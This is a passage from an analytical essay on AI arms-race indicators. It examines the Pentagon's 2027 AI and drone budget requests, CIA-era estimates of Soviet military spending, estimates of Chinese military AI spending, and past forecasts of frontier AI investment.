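That day Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as safety required, despite business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes no condition about what rivals do. Mowshowitz, however, had read the prospectus as ruling out most pacing by Anthropic alone. New shareholders can't easily overrule a decision to slow down, since the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Anthropic's future accounts may show whether the share of compute going to research falls, but a company could also slow down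 by moving researchers and machines to safety work, which would leave that share unchanged.

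## The Pentagon's budget request for 2027

Unlike Anthropic, which can commit to years of compute by signing contracts, the Pentagon must first ask Congress for the money. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) thought the Pentagon was spending too little on AI to amount to an arms race. He still saw dangers in military competition over AI, including that competitors who believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In a later interview that Rodriguez summarised, he put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" that depends on whose military culture can put the technology to use.

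The requests have since grown sharply. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027 it asked for $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, $20.6 billion for defences against drones, and another $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders to their forces. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a defence budget for 2027.

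### Which lines overlap

Three items in the request attracted most of the attention: $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones; $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers; and $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", meaning computing that the government owns. The last two sound like the same thing under two names. The Department of War published a line-by-line list that settles the matter, apart from the $1 billion in the regular budget that Breaking Defense reported:

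| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| DAWG, from reconciliation | 53.6 |
| DAWG, from the regular budget | 1.0 |
| Data centres, chips and supercomputers | 29.5 |
| AI equipment for the Pentagon's information systems agency | 4.2 |
| The same agency's costs of operating AI infrastructure | 12.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (classified) | 2.4 |
| AI demonstration projects | 0.5 |
| Total | 103.5 |

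The three well-known items don't overlap and total $88.3 billion. But the department also quotes a total of $46.0 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, which includes the $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion items. Adding that figure to the three items would count $33.7 billion twice.

The drone totals are just as easy to misread, because two Department of War documents divide the money differently. In the *Overview* (2026), the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems includes $39.2 billion of DAWG's reconciliation money, and the $20.6 billion for counter-drone defences includes the other $14.4 billion. In the *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, the $20.6 billion is instead for autonomous systems *outside* DAWG's $53.6 billion. Each document's figures add up to a little over $74 billion, but mixing figures from the two would give a wrong total.

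### What the money would buy

Most of DAWG's $53.6 billion would go on equipment and the means to use it. The department wants $16.9 billion to buy unmanned vehicles for air, land and sea, $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Another $4.3 billion would pay for operators, exercises and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8%, would go on software and controls that let autonomous systems work together. Even if this software is sophisticated, it is far from AI that could do most of the intellectual work of skilled people.

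The reconciliation request includes a separate $47.0 billion for missiles, and the department gives their quantities as well as their costs. A PAC-3 interceptor for the Army costs about $4.3 million both in the batch that tops up the 2026 order and in the batch for 2027, so a larger bill means more interceptors rather than higher prices. The department gives no quantities for DAWG's drones or for the AI data centres. If chip and memory prices keep rising, the $29.5 billion will buy less computing than it would have when officials drew up the request.

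The computing portion of the request most resembles a frontier laboratory's spending. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes secure data centres at several sites, built to handle top-secret intelligence and equipped with the latest graphics processors. The department's plans include a "strategic training core", regional centres alongside military commands, and smaller computers in containers for use in the field. The training core could adapt existing models to secret data or, if it were large enough, in principle train a frontier model. Much of the other hardware would presumably run models trained by others. The budget doesn't show how the money is divided between these uses.

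The Pentagon's account of its strategy suggests that it expects to buy frontier models rather than build them. Its GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to commercial models from leading American laboratories. The department requested $6.8 billion to build AI into its weapons, systems and daily work, using commercial technology and its own, but it doesn't state how much of that money would go to the laboratories.

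Research into AI methods for military and business purposes would receive $2.2 billion. This research could contribute to advanced AI, though the request does not make more general AI a goal. The department's wider science and technology budget would fall by 8%, to $25.7 billion. Officials attribute the fall partly to $6.2 billion of reconciliation money in 2026, which let them start some projects early, so the fall is weak evidence of declining interest in science.

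The total under the budget's "research and development" heading doesn't show how much would go to research. According to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), funding under that heading would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, and $124.9 billion of the new total depends on reconciliation. That $124.9 billion includes all of DAWG's $53.6 billion and another $40.6 billion for industrial suppliers and critical minerals. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the military can buy items with research money, though it doesn't usually buy large numbers of one thing.

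### How much of the budget is AI?

Scharre's figure of 1% depends on what counts as AI, which has no natural boundary. The department puts "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in one category, although a drone that a soldier steers by remote control may contain no AI. A missile that recognises its target is listed under munitions, even if it contains a good deal of AI. The AI total includes $2.3 billion for a battle-management system and a network for directing fire.

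These are the shares under four definitions, each wider than the last:

| What counts as AI | Full request | Share of the $1,450 billion total | Without reconciliation | Share of the $1,100 billion regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research into AI methods | $2.2 billion | 0.2% | at most $2.2 billion | 0.2% |
| All AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% | $12.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Plus autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% | $27.3 billion | 2.5% |
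| Plus counter-drone defences | $133.1 billion | 9.2% | $33.5 billion | 3.0% |

By the department's own definition, AI's share of the regular budget is still very close to Scharre's 1%. Nearly all of the apparent change since he wrote comes from reconciliation money or from counting drones. The $12.5 billion figure may be slightly too high, because it could include some of the smaller AI items in the reconciliation request.

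### A 24,070% increase

DAWG's budget would rise by 24,070% in a year. The percentage is so large because DAWG began as a small office in 2025, and the Pentagon now wants to pay for much of its drone programme through it. DAWG absorbed Replicator, a scheme begun under President Biden to buy thousands of cheap drones, and the armed services were already buying drones through their own budgets.

A fairer comparison uses all autonomous systems and counter-drone defences in both years. The department also calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", so setting all of it against a single year's spending exaggerates the growth. The third row below spreads it over three years, which is only an illustration, since the department gives no period:

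| Comparison | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | 24,070% |
| All drones and counter-drone defences | $16.5 billion | $74.6 billion | 352% |
| The same, with reconciliation money spread over three years | $16.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 136% |
| The same, without the 2027 reconciliation money | $16.5 billion | $21.0 billion | 27% |

The 2026 figure is what the Pentagon requested, and if it also included some reconciliation money, the regular budget is growing faster than 27%. Even so, a rise of about a quarter describes the Pentagon's secure plans more plausibly than a rise of 24,070%.

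### What Congress had granted by December 2026

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said it was relying on reconciliation because the process allows more time to commit the money, suits one-off increases, and works well for technology that is changing quickly. Reconciliation also needs no opposition votes if the governing party is united.

Republicans were divided over the administration's plan to get $350 billion through reconciliation. The House Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill matched the regular request and left that money out, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the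 Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option".

The House adopted a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the request. It passed by two votes, and the Senate didn't vote on one before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Democrats won both chambers in those elections. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

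The regular budget was unfinished too. The House wanted to change little in the regular request for major weapons. Its policy bill would authorise $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for selected systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less, according to an earlier version of the same report. A policy bill authorises programmes, but the Pentagon can't spend money until Congress appropriates it.

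In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular appropriations. Its bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, including the additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, roughly 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee objected more to the use of reconciliation than to the purpose of the spending. It argued that companies won't invest in new production based on a single payment, and that reconciliation money doesn't continue under a stopgap law.

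None of these bills had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap was funding the government at roughly existing levels until 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a Republican senator who expected another to last until February or March. Congress had therefore neither approved nor formally rejected the large increases for drones and AI computing.

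The White House could request only a limited number of exceptions to the old funding levels in the next stopgap, so it had to prioritise. Its requests included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, more than $20 billion for submarines, and permission to start building a new battleship, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Akin's summary isn't a complete list, but it mentions neither drones nor AI data centres, which suggests that AI computing was not among the administration's most urgent military priorities.

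### Do the thresholds for an arms race give the same answer?

The common 8% threshold covers three years of growth on both sides, but the department's figures for 2025 to 2027 allow only two yearly growth rates. The total rose by 17% in 2026, from $861.9 billion to $1,009.1 billion. Growth in 2027 depends entirely on which budget is used:

| Budget for 2027 | Total | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
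| Full request | $1,450.0 billion | +44% |
| Request without reconciliation | $1,100.0 billion | +9% |
| A full year of stopgap funding at the 2026 level | $857.6 billion | −15% |

The full request is well above the threshold. The regular request exceeds it by one percentage point before inflation, and inflation of even 1% would push it below. A full year of stopgap funding would fall short, although lawmakers will probably allow some exceptions that raise the total. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat, expected such exceptions to raise defence spending above the 2026 rate.

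The 15% fall overstates any real reduction in military effort because the 2026 total includes $151.5 billion of reconciliation money, which the Pentagon will spend over several years. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, officials had committed only half of its money. If only half of the $151.5 billion is counted towards 2026, growth that year drops from 17% to about 8%, which is at the threshold. The regular budget, which excludes reconciliation money, grew by 1%.

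The United States looks like a country in an arms race if the test uses requests, but not if it uses the money Congress had granted for 2027 by December. The second result could still change, because granting the regular request alone would make the regular budget 28% larger than in 2026. On this definition, there is a race only if China's spending also passes the test.

The threshold doesn't work well when applied to AI spending alone. The $4.2 billion budget line for AI equipment had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Any funding would therefore count as infinite growth, even if the Pentagon had only closed an older programme and moved its computers to the new one.

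### Wars, industrial policy and new labels

The department's *Overview* describes its computing plans as a way to "win the AI arms race", and several other budget documents refer to staying ahead of adversaries. This language is weak evidence that the request is a reaction to China, because a department asking for $1.45 trillion has a strong incentive to emphasise threats. The documents also don't link any change in the request to a particular Chinese decision.

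The war in Ukraine explains the drone money at least as well as the AI race does, because a country could draw lessons from the war without any view on advanced AI. Whitney pointed to the large numbers of cheap drones fighting other drones there, and said the United States had to learn to use the same methods to protect its forces. He also said the technology was changing in weeks, while defence production usually takes years.

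The war with Iran had a clearer effect on missiles. The $4.8 billion request for THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, is partly to replace those used in the past year. The administration separately asked for $67 billion for the war, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But the war can't explain why the total is so high, because President Trump announced on 7 January 2026, more than seven weeks before the fighting began, that he wanted $1.5 trillion.

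Much of the request is industrial policy. The department wants $113.1 billion for defence manufacturing and its supply chains, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals, and its slides include a promise of hundreds of thousands of jobs. Even the $16.9 billion for unmanned vehicles is partly meant to encourage manufacturers to expand. These purchases could help in a war with China, but the department might have requested them anyway to support American factories.

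Some of the growth is probably existing spending under a new label. The department wants the new computing programme to replace scattered groups of processors that its offices bought separately. If the 2027 budget gathers that spending in one place, spending on the new programme will appear to jump even where the Pentagon is only replacing equipment. None of the documents gives a total for the old processors, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain most of a $46.0 billion request.

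*Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. This willingness is the most convincing sign that the Pentagon cares about drones. Such cuts would be stronger evidence than a request for extra money, which doesn't require the department to give anything up. However, they would be evidence of a race to have more drones, not necessarily more advanced AI, and none had followed by early December.

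### When companies pay for the frontier

The Pentagon's computing request is large by military standards but modest by those of the technology industry. The full $46.0 billion, spread over several years, is about what Microsoft alone invested in the third quarter of 2026 and about 6% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest that year. Those companies already had the money, whereas the Pentagon had only requested it.

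The difference is larger for research. The Pentagon requested $2.2 billion for a full year of research into AI methods, which is well under half of what Anthropic spent in six months on compute for training, research and internal use. Secret programmes may add to this, but the classified AI item in the reconciliation request is only $2.4 billion.

An observer who relied on military budgets would therefore have missed most of the growth in spending on frontier AI. Even if Scharre is right that defence spending on AI was too small for an arms race, companies could still have been racing to build advanced AI. The observer could also have mistaken a rise in military spending for growth in frontier AI spending. If Congress had granted DAWG's whole request, military spending on autonomy would have risen sharply with no change in the laboratories' research budgets.

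A government can also compete without spending much. The administration's AI Action Plan aims to limit regulation and speed up the construction of data centres, which helps American laboratories at little cost to the Pentagon. The military also supports the laboratories when it buys access to their commercial models, but those payments would appear in the laboratories' revenue with those of other customers.

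Military budgets would become a better guide to the AI race if the government began to finance frontier training itself. The proposed training core could begin this, depending on its size and on whether the Pentagon used it to build new models or adapt commercial ones. Since the government would own the machines, their cost would appear in the defence budget, but details of the training would probably stay secret.

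## Estimates of Soviet military spending and of Chinese military AI spending

The usual definition of an arms race requires fast growth on both sides, but only the United States publishes its military budget line by line. China announces a single total each year and discloses little about what it buys. The Soviet Union also published one annual defence figure during the Cold War. Almost nobody in the West believed it, so the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent decades producing its own estimates. The agency's successes and mistakes are a good guide to what anyone can learn about a rival's hidden budget, including how much of it goes to AI.

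### What the Soviet army would have cost in America

Satellite photographs showed Soviet tanks and submarines but not what they cost, so the CIA estimated what the United States would have to spend to build, man and operate the same forces. According to the CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980), analysts listed Soviet forces and everything that supported them, multiplied each item by its estimated American cost, and added up the results.

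Soldiers made up about 35% of the total. The analysts valued each one at the pay of an American doing a similar job. Weapons and buildings made up another 30%, based on estimates of the number and design of the weapons Soviet factories produced. Operations and maintenance made up about 20%. The analysts were least confident in their figure for research, which they could estimate only as a whole.

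By this method, Soviet defence cost about $165 billion in 1979, roughly 50% more than American defence at $108 billion. The agency thought its recent totals were unlikely to be wrong by more than 10%, but admitted that this judgement was partly subjective.

The method has an odd consequence, which is that Soviet spending rises when American soldiers get a pay rise. Suppose that the average American soldier costs $13,000 a year. The Soviet Union had 4.3 million people in uniform and the United States 2.1 million. With round figures for everything else, a 10% pay rise has this effect, in billions of dollars:

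| | Before the pay rise | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet soldiers | 55.9 | 61.5 |
| Other Soviet costs | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| **Soviet total** | **165.9** | **171.5** |
| American soldiers | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| Other American costs | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| **American total** | **107.3** | **110.0** |
| **Gap** | **58.6** | **61.5** |

The Soviet Union appears to spend $5.6 billion more without recruiting any more soldiers, and its lead over the United States grows by $2.9 billion. The Soviet total is about 55% above the American one in both columns, though critics have emphasized the increase. The CIA also used constant prices within each report, so a pay rise would have lifted the Soviet figures for every year without creating much false growth between them. Its analysts knew about the effect, since they could use the agency's costing program to test how military pay and American inflation changed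 the results.

A more serious problem is that countries buy more of whatever is cheap for them. For example, country A might have four soldiers and one aircraft, and country B two soldiers and two aircraft. In B, a soldier costs 5 and an aircraft 10, so at B's prices both forces are worth 30. In A, a soldier costs 1 and an aircraft 10, so at A's prices A's force is worth 14 and B's is worth 22. Each country compares better at the other's prices than at its own. Economists call this the index number problem, and neither answer is the correct one.

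The Soviet Union had many poorly paid conscripts, so valuing its military effort at American prices made it look larger. The CIA found that Soviet military spending in 1979 was about 50% higher than American spending when both were measured in American prices, but about 30% higher in Soviet prices. Wages explain only part of this difference, because the Soviet lead was still 40% in dollars when the analysts left out uniformed personnel.

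In *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, a 1980 statement to Congress, the RAND economist Becker suspected that a more detailed comparison in rubles would shrink the lead further. The CIA rarely attempted one, arguing that some American equipment had no ruble price because Soviet factories couldn't have made it. There was also little demand in Washington for such comparisons. The head of Air Force intelligence considered costs in rubles "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

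### The revision of 1976

The CIA needed rubles for a different question, which was how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy. In May 1976 it announced that its previous answer had been badly wrong. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a history by a former CIA economist, gives the old and new figures:

| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 (1970 prices) | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
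| Spending in 1975 (1970 prices) | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national output | under 8% | 11–13% |

The estimate of Soviet military spending in rubles for 1975 rose by between 62% and 76%, though people often describe the increase as a doubling. About 90% of the change in the ruble estimates came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, which showed that producing the weapons analysts had already counted took far more resources than they had thought. Their estimate in dollars hardly changed.

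This could reasonably have made the Soviet Union look weaker, since paying more for the same forces implied a less efficient economy. Representative Les Aspin drew that conclusion and expected Moscow to find further expansion difficult. Others took the new figures as proof that the Soviet Union was determined to achieve military superiority. They also had a point, because a government that devotes an eighth of its output to defence must care about it a great deal.

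It also damaged the agency's reputation. Becker quotes a CIA official who joked that everyone in Washington except the government's cleaners was studying the cost of Soviet defence. Many people didn't believe that prices alone could explain so large a change, and some suspected that the Pentagon had pressured the analysts.

A second error was more serious for detecting a race. In the late 1970s the CIA kept forecasting that Soviet defence spending would grow by 4–5% a year. A 1981 study, drawing on more than 40 research projects, concluded that spending would have to rise throughout the decade. But in 1983 the agency announced that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976, and that total spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. Noren recalls that senior officials in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new estimates because President Reagan's military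 build-up was under way.

By 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency had moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, suggested that Soviet leaders may have considered the foreign threat manageable and their existing purchases sufficient. If he was right, they were not racing in the way the earlier figures had implied.

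### Holzman's charge and the agency's defence

The economist Franklyn Holzman was among the most persistent critics of the estimates of Soviet military spending. In *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, Holzman (1994) argued that a committee that reviewed the estimates for the House of Representatives had been too lenient, even though it had "serious reservations" about some of the methods. He also argued that inflated estimates had led the United States to spend $500–800 billion more than it needed to between 1979 and 1988.

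The agency defended its method as the only one that could compare the two forces as a whole. You can't add missiles to soldiers without a common unit, and money at least takes account of quality as well as numbers. The internal CIA memo *Dollar Cost Analysis of Soviet Defense Activities* (1981) maintained that the dollar figures were consistent enough to show trends, but conceded that people occasionally misused them and that they "may inspire as much public confusion as insight". The agency had long warned that dollar costs did not measure Soviet military strength or the burden on the Soviet economy.

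The defence of the method is fairly convincing, but the claim about trends is less so, because the memo dates from December 1981, when the agency was still overestimating the growth of Soviet spending. Holzman's sum depends on what Washington would have done with better estimates, though there is good evidence that the figures mattered. Becker quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown telling Congress in 1978 that the Soviet effort largely accounted for the size of the American budget. One of his successors, Caspar Weinberger, said in 1983, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget."

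Yet American spending continued to rise for several years after the CIA lowered its estimate. Budgets take time to change, so this is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that the estimates were partly a justification for increases that officials wanted anyway. The estimates could also discourage spending. In the 1960s the Pentagon used CIA cost figures to work out that protecting 70% of American industry would cost $3 for every extra dollar the Soviet Union put into attacking it, which was an argument against building missile defences.

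### How large is China's military budget?

In March 2026 China announced a defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion, 7% more than in 2025. The Pentagon's regular request for 2027 is four times as large. Most foreign analysts think the official Chinese figure is too low, but they disagree widely on how much higher actual spending is.

In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China was spending 40–90% more than it announced. The same gap would imply spending of $385–525 billion in 2026. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists some earlier estimates. They range from $290 billion, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), to about $700 billion, which a Republican senator attributed to an internal government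 document. Nobody outside the government can check the $700 billion figure because the method behind it is not public.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A RAND study found that China's official military budget left out foreign weapons purchases, paramilitary forces, nuclear weapons and subsidies to the arms industry, among other things. China claims its equipment budget includes research, but Beaver doubts it.

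Beaver calculates that China's 2.3 million soldiers would have cost $209.8 billion in 2016 at American rates of pay, almost as much as China's entire official military budget that year. He also cites estimates that Chinese soldiers earn about a quarter of what American soldiers do, after allowing for differences in skill. On that basis, China's $87 billion of personnel spending in 2021 was worth $356 billion, with the extra $269 billion coming entirely from the pay adjustment.

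Some adjustment is clearly right, because $87 billion pays for far more soldiers in China than in the United States. But a full adjustment has the same problem as the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending. China would presumably employ fewer soldiers if each cost $90,000 a year. A 10% pay rise for American troops would also add about $36 billion to China's estimated spending.

### Counting AI in procurement notices

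None of these totals shows how much China's military spends on AI. Researchers have tried to estimate that spending from the notices the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes when it buys equipment. The best-known attempt is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment.

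That was a little under 1% of China's official defence budget, and close to Scharre's estimate for the United States. The two figures don't cover the same things, so the similarity is only suggestive. The Chinese figure leaves out secret purchases, soldiers' and researchers' pay, and work that military institutes do for themselves. It can also miss AI inside a larger weapon if the notice describes only the weapon.

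Secret purchases matter most, because an army is likely to hide the projects it considers most important. Suppose an army spends $60 billion on equipment and publishes contracts for half of that, and AI accounts for 0.5% of the published half. It spends $300 million on AI in total if AI's share of the unpublished half is the same, but $600 million if that share is three times as high. Readers of the published contracts can't tell which assumption is right.

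A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. This total can't be compared with the earlier 343 contracts to measure growth in purchases, because the studies cover periods of different lengths and selected contracts differently. The newer study is mainly about suppliers, and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract, including many private companies with no obvious ties to the state.

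CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examined the PLA's requests for proposals, which describe what it wants before anyone has agreed to supply it. Many were for help with command, surveillance and targeting. The requests are useful evidence of the PLA's priorities but weak evidence of its spending, because they may never lead to purchases. The $1.6 billion is best treated as a rough minimum for 2020, and it is too old to compare with the Pentagon's request for 2027.

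### Companies, state funds and cheap engineers

Even a complete list of military contracts would leave out much of what China's government does to support AI. Under its policy of military–civil fusion, it encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Beaver concludes that supposedly civilian state companies are probably doing a lot of military research. But an analyst who counts Alibaba's data centres as part of China's military effort because the army might use them would, to be consistent, have to count Amazon's far larger ones as part of America's.

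State investment funds can also confuse comparisons. The third phase of China's national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. The fund buys stakes in companies over many years, and the state may get some of the money back, so comparing the whole sum with one year of American grants would exaggerate China's effort. Adding the fund's investments to chipmakers' spending on factories would also count some of the money twice, as with Google's investment in Anthropic.

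National figures also leave out a lot of support. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that companies compete for 80% of state support at the local level. About a third of industries receive support for only one year, and a quarter receive it for more than a decade, so a single year's support can be a poor guide to the state's commitment.

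The wage adjustment that works for soldiers is unsuitable for AI. Suppose China spends $4 billion on engineers and $6 billion on chips for an AI project. If the engineers cost half as much as American engineers, the project is worth 2 × 4 + 6 = $14 billion at American prices. Multiplying the whole budget by four, as for soldiers' pay, would give $40 billion. If US export controls also force China to pay 50% more for the same computing power, its chips are worth only $4 billion and the project $12 billion. China's most sought-after AI researchers are no longer cheap. The more of an AI budget goes to chips and top researchers, the more accurate the ordinary exchange rate is.

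### Is China's government racing to advanced AI?

On one reading, Beijing mainly wants factories, hospitals, government offices and weapons to use existing AI. CSIS describes a strategy of investing in core industries, promoting cheap open models and spreading AI throughout the economy under an initiative called "AI+", on the theory that specialised models will bring benefits sooner than frontier models. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to advanced AI, has distracted American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal in the AI race.

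China's use of industrial robots fits this account. Its factories had about 2.03 million in 2024, more than five times as many as those in the United States. Surveys of AI use are less clear. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A McKinsey survey in 2025 put the two regions almost level, and Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese people. These figures measure current use, though, and a country can be behind even when its government has made wide use a priority.

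The case that China is racing starts with its 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going on to superintelligence. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, reports that leading Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI, and that the state supports other approaches, such as systems modelled on the brain. If these approaches need less compute, China could be pursuing advanced AI seriously without building data centres on the American scale.

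China's modest spending on compute is also hard to interpret because it could reflect either a lack of interest in AGI or export controls that prevent a very interested government from buying chips. The best test is what Beijing does when chips are available. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. A government preparing for a long competition might do that to build up its own chip industry, but one that believed the race would end in two or three years would be very unlikely to.

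On balance, the evidence favours the first reading for the government and the second for a few companies. However, the government could change its mind quickly, and a secret programme would not appear in its public initiatives.

### Do the two countries respond to each other?

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 7% in 2026. China published the 2026 figure two months after President Trump announced his goal of a $1.5 trillion US defence budget. The steady growth suggests that Beijing is following its own long-term plan rather than reacting to US plans. China's official growth rate is also below the 8% threshold commonly used to define an arms race, whatever Congress decides about the Pentagon's request.

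Hidden spending could change that result. If China's true budget is 50% larger than the official one, the hidden part would have to grow by about 10% a year for the total to grow by 8%. Foreign estimates are far too imprecise to rule that out.

Reactions are easier to see in policy than in budgets. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, much larger than the first two, followed in 2024. But the earlier phases date from 2014 and 2019, so China was already trying to make its own chips before the controls. If the controls did increase China's spending, China was responding to a ban rather than to an American budget, and a reaction coefficient estimated from the two countries' spending would not measure that response.

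American officials often cite China. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A recommendation based on China's supposed aims relies on an estimate that may be wrong.

### What a wrong estimate can do

Richardson's equations show how much damage an overestimate can do. Take the earlier example of two identical countries whose spending settles, with brakes of 0.3 and reaction coefficients of 0.2, and suppose that each overestimates the other's spending by a factor m. Each country reacts to the inflated figure, so its reaction to the true one becomes 0.2m, and spending settles only if

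0.09 > 0.04m²

The two sides are equal when m is 1.5, so a stable rivalry turns into a runaway race if both countries overestimate each other's budgets by more than 50%. Each would then see the other's budget rise and take this as proof that its estimate had been right. If only one country overestimates, it would have to do so by more than 125% to cause a runaway race.

This also complicates the search for past arms races. American officials in 1980 were responding to growth in Soviet military purchases that the CIA later decided had not happened. A statistician using the corrected figures might find no reaction, because they show flat Soviet purchases while American spending rose. To detect the reaction, researchers need the estimates that officials had at the time.

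Underestimates are dangerous too. SIPRI relied heavily on official Soviet statistics in the 1970s and reported flat spending of $61–63 billion a year, less than half the CIA's figure. It later raised its estimates substantially. A government that trusted the original series would have seen no build-up in the early 1970s, although both American intelligence agencies later agreed that Soviet spending grew quickly in those years. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to infer from a few hundred published contracts that China's army had little interest in the technology, when it was training a model on machines listed in a civilian company's accounts.

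## Forecasts of AI investment checked against what was spent

The CIA misjudged spending that the Soviet Union was hiding. American technology companies publish their spending every quarter, but forecasters have still missed it by wide margins, usually by expecting too little. Some of these errors look larger than they are because critics compare a forecast of one quantity with the outcome of another. For example, a forecast of the cost of training a single model can't be checked against the world's annual AI investment, which is more than a thousand times as large.

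### Cotra's billion-dollar training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of when companies would have enough compute to train AI that transforms the economy. She assumed that compute for the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, in 2020 dollars, and about $100 billion by 2040, with an eventual ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

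*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes her reasons for both figures. Reaching $1 billion would require spending to double about every six months, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford. She based the $100 billion on how much a company could raise. The largest technology companies each had at least $50 billion in cash, and she thought one might borrow another $100–500 billion for such a project. She then allowed for the whole project costing 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final training run.

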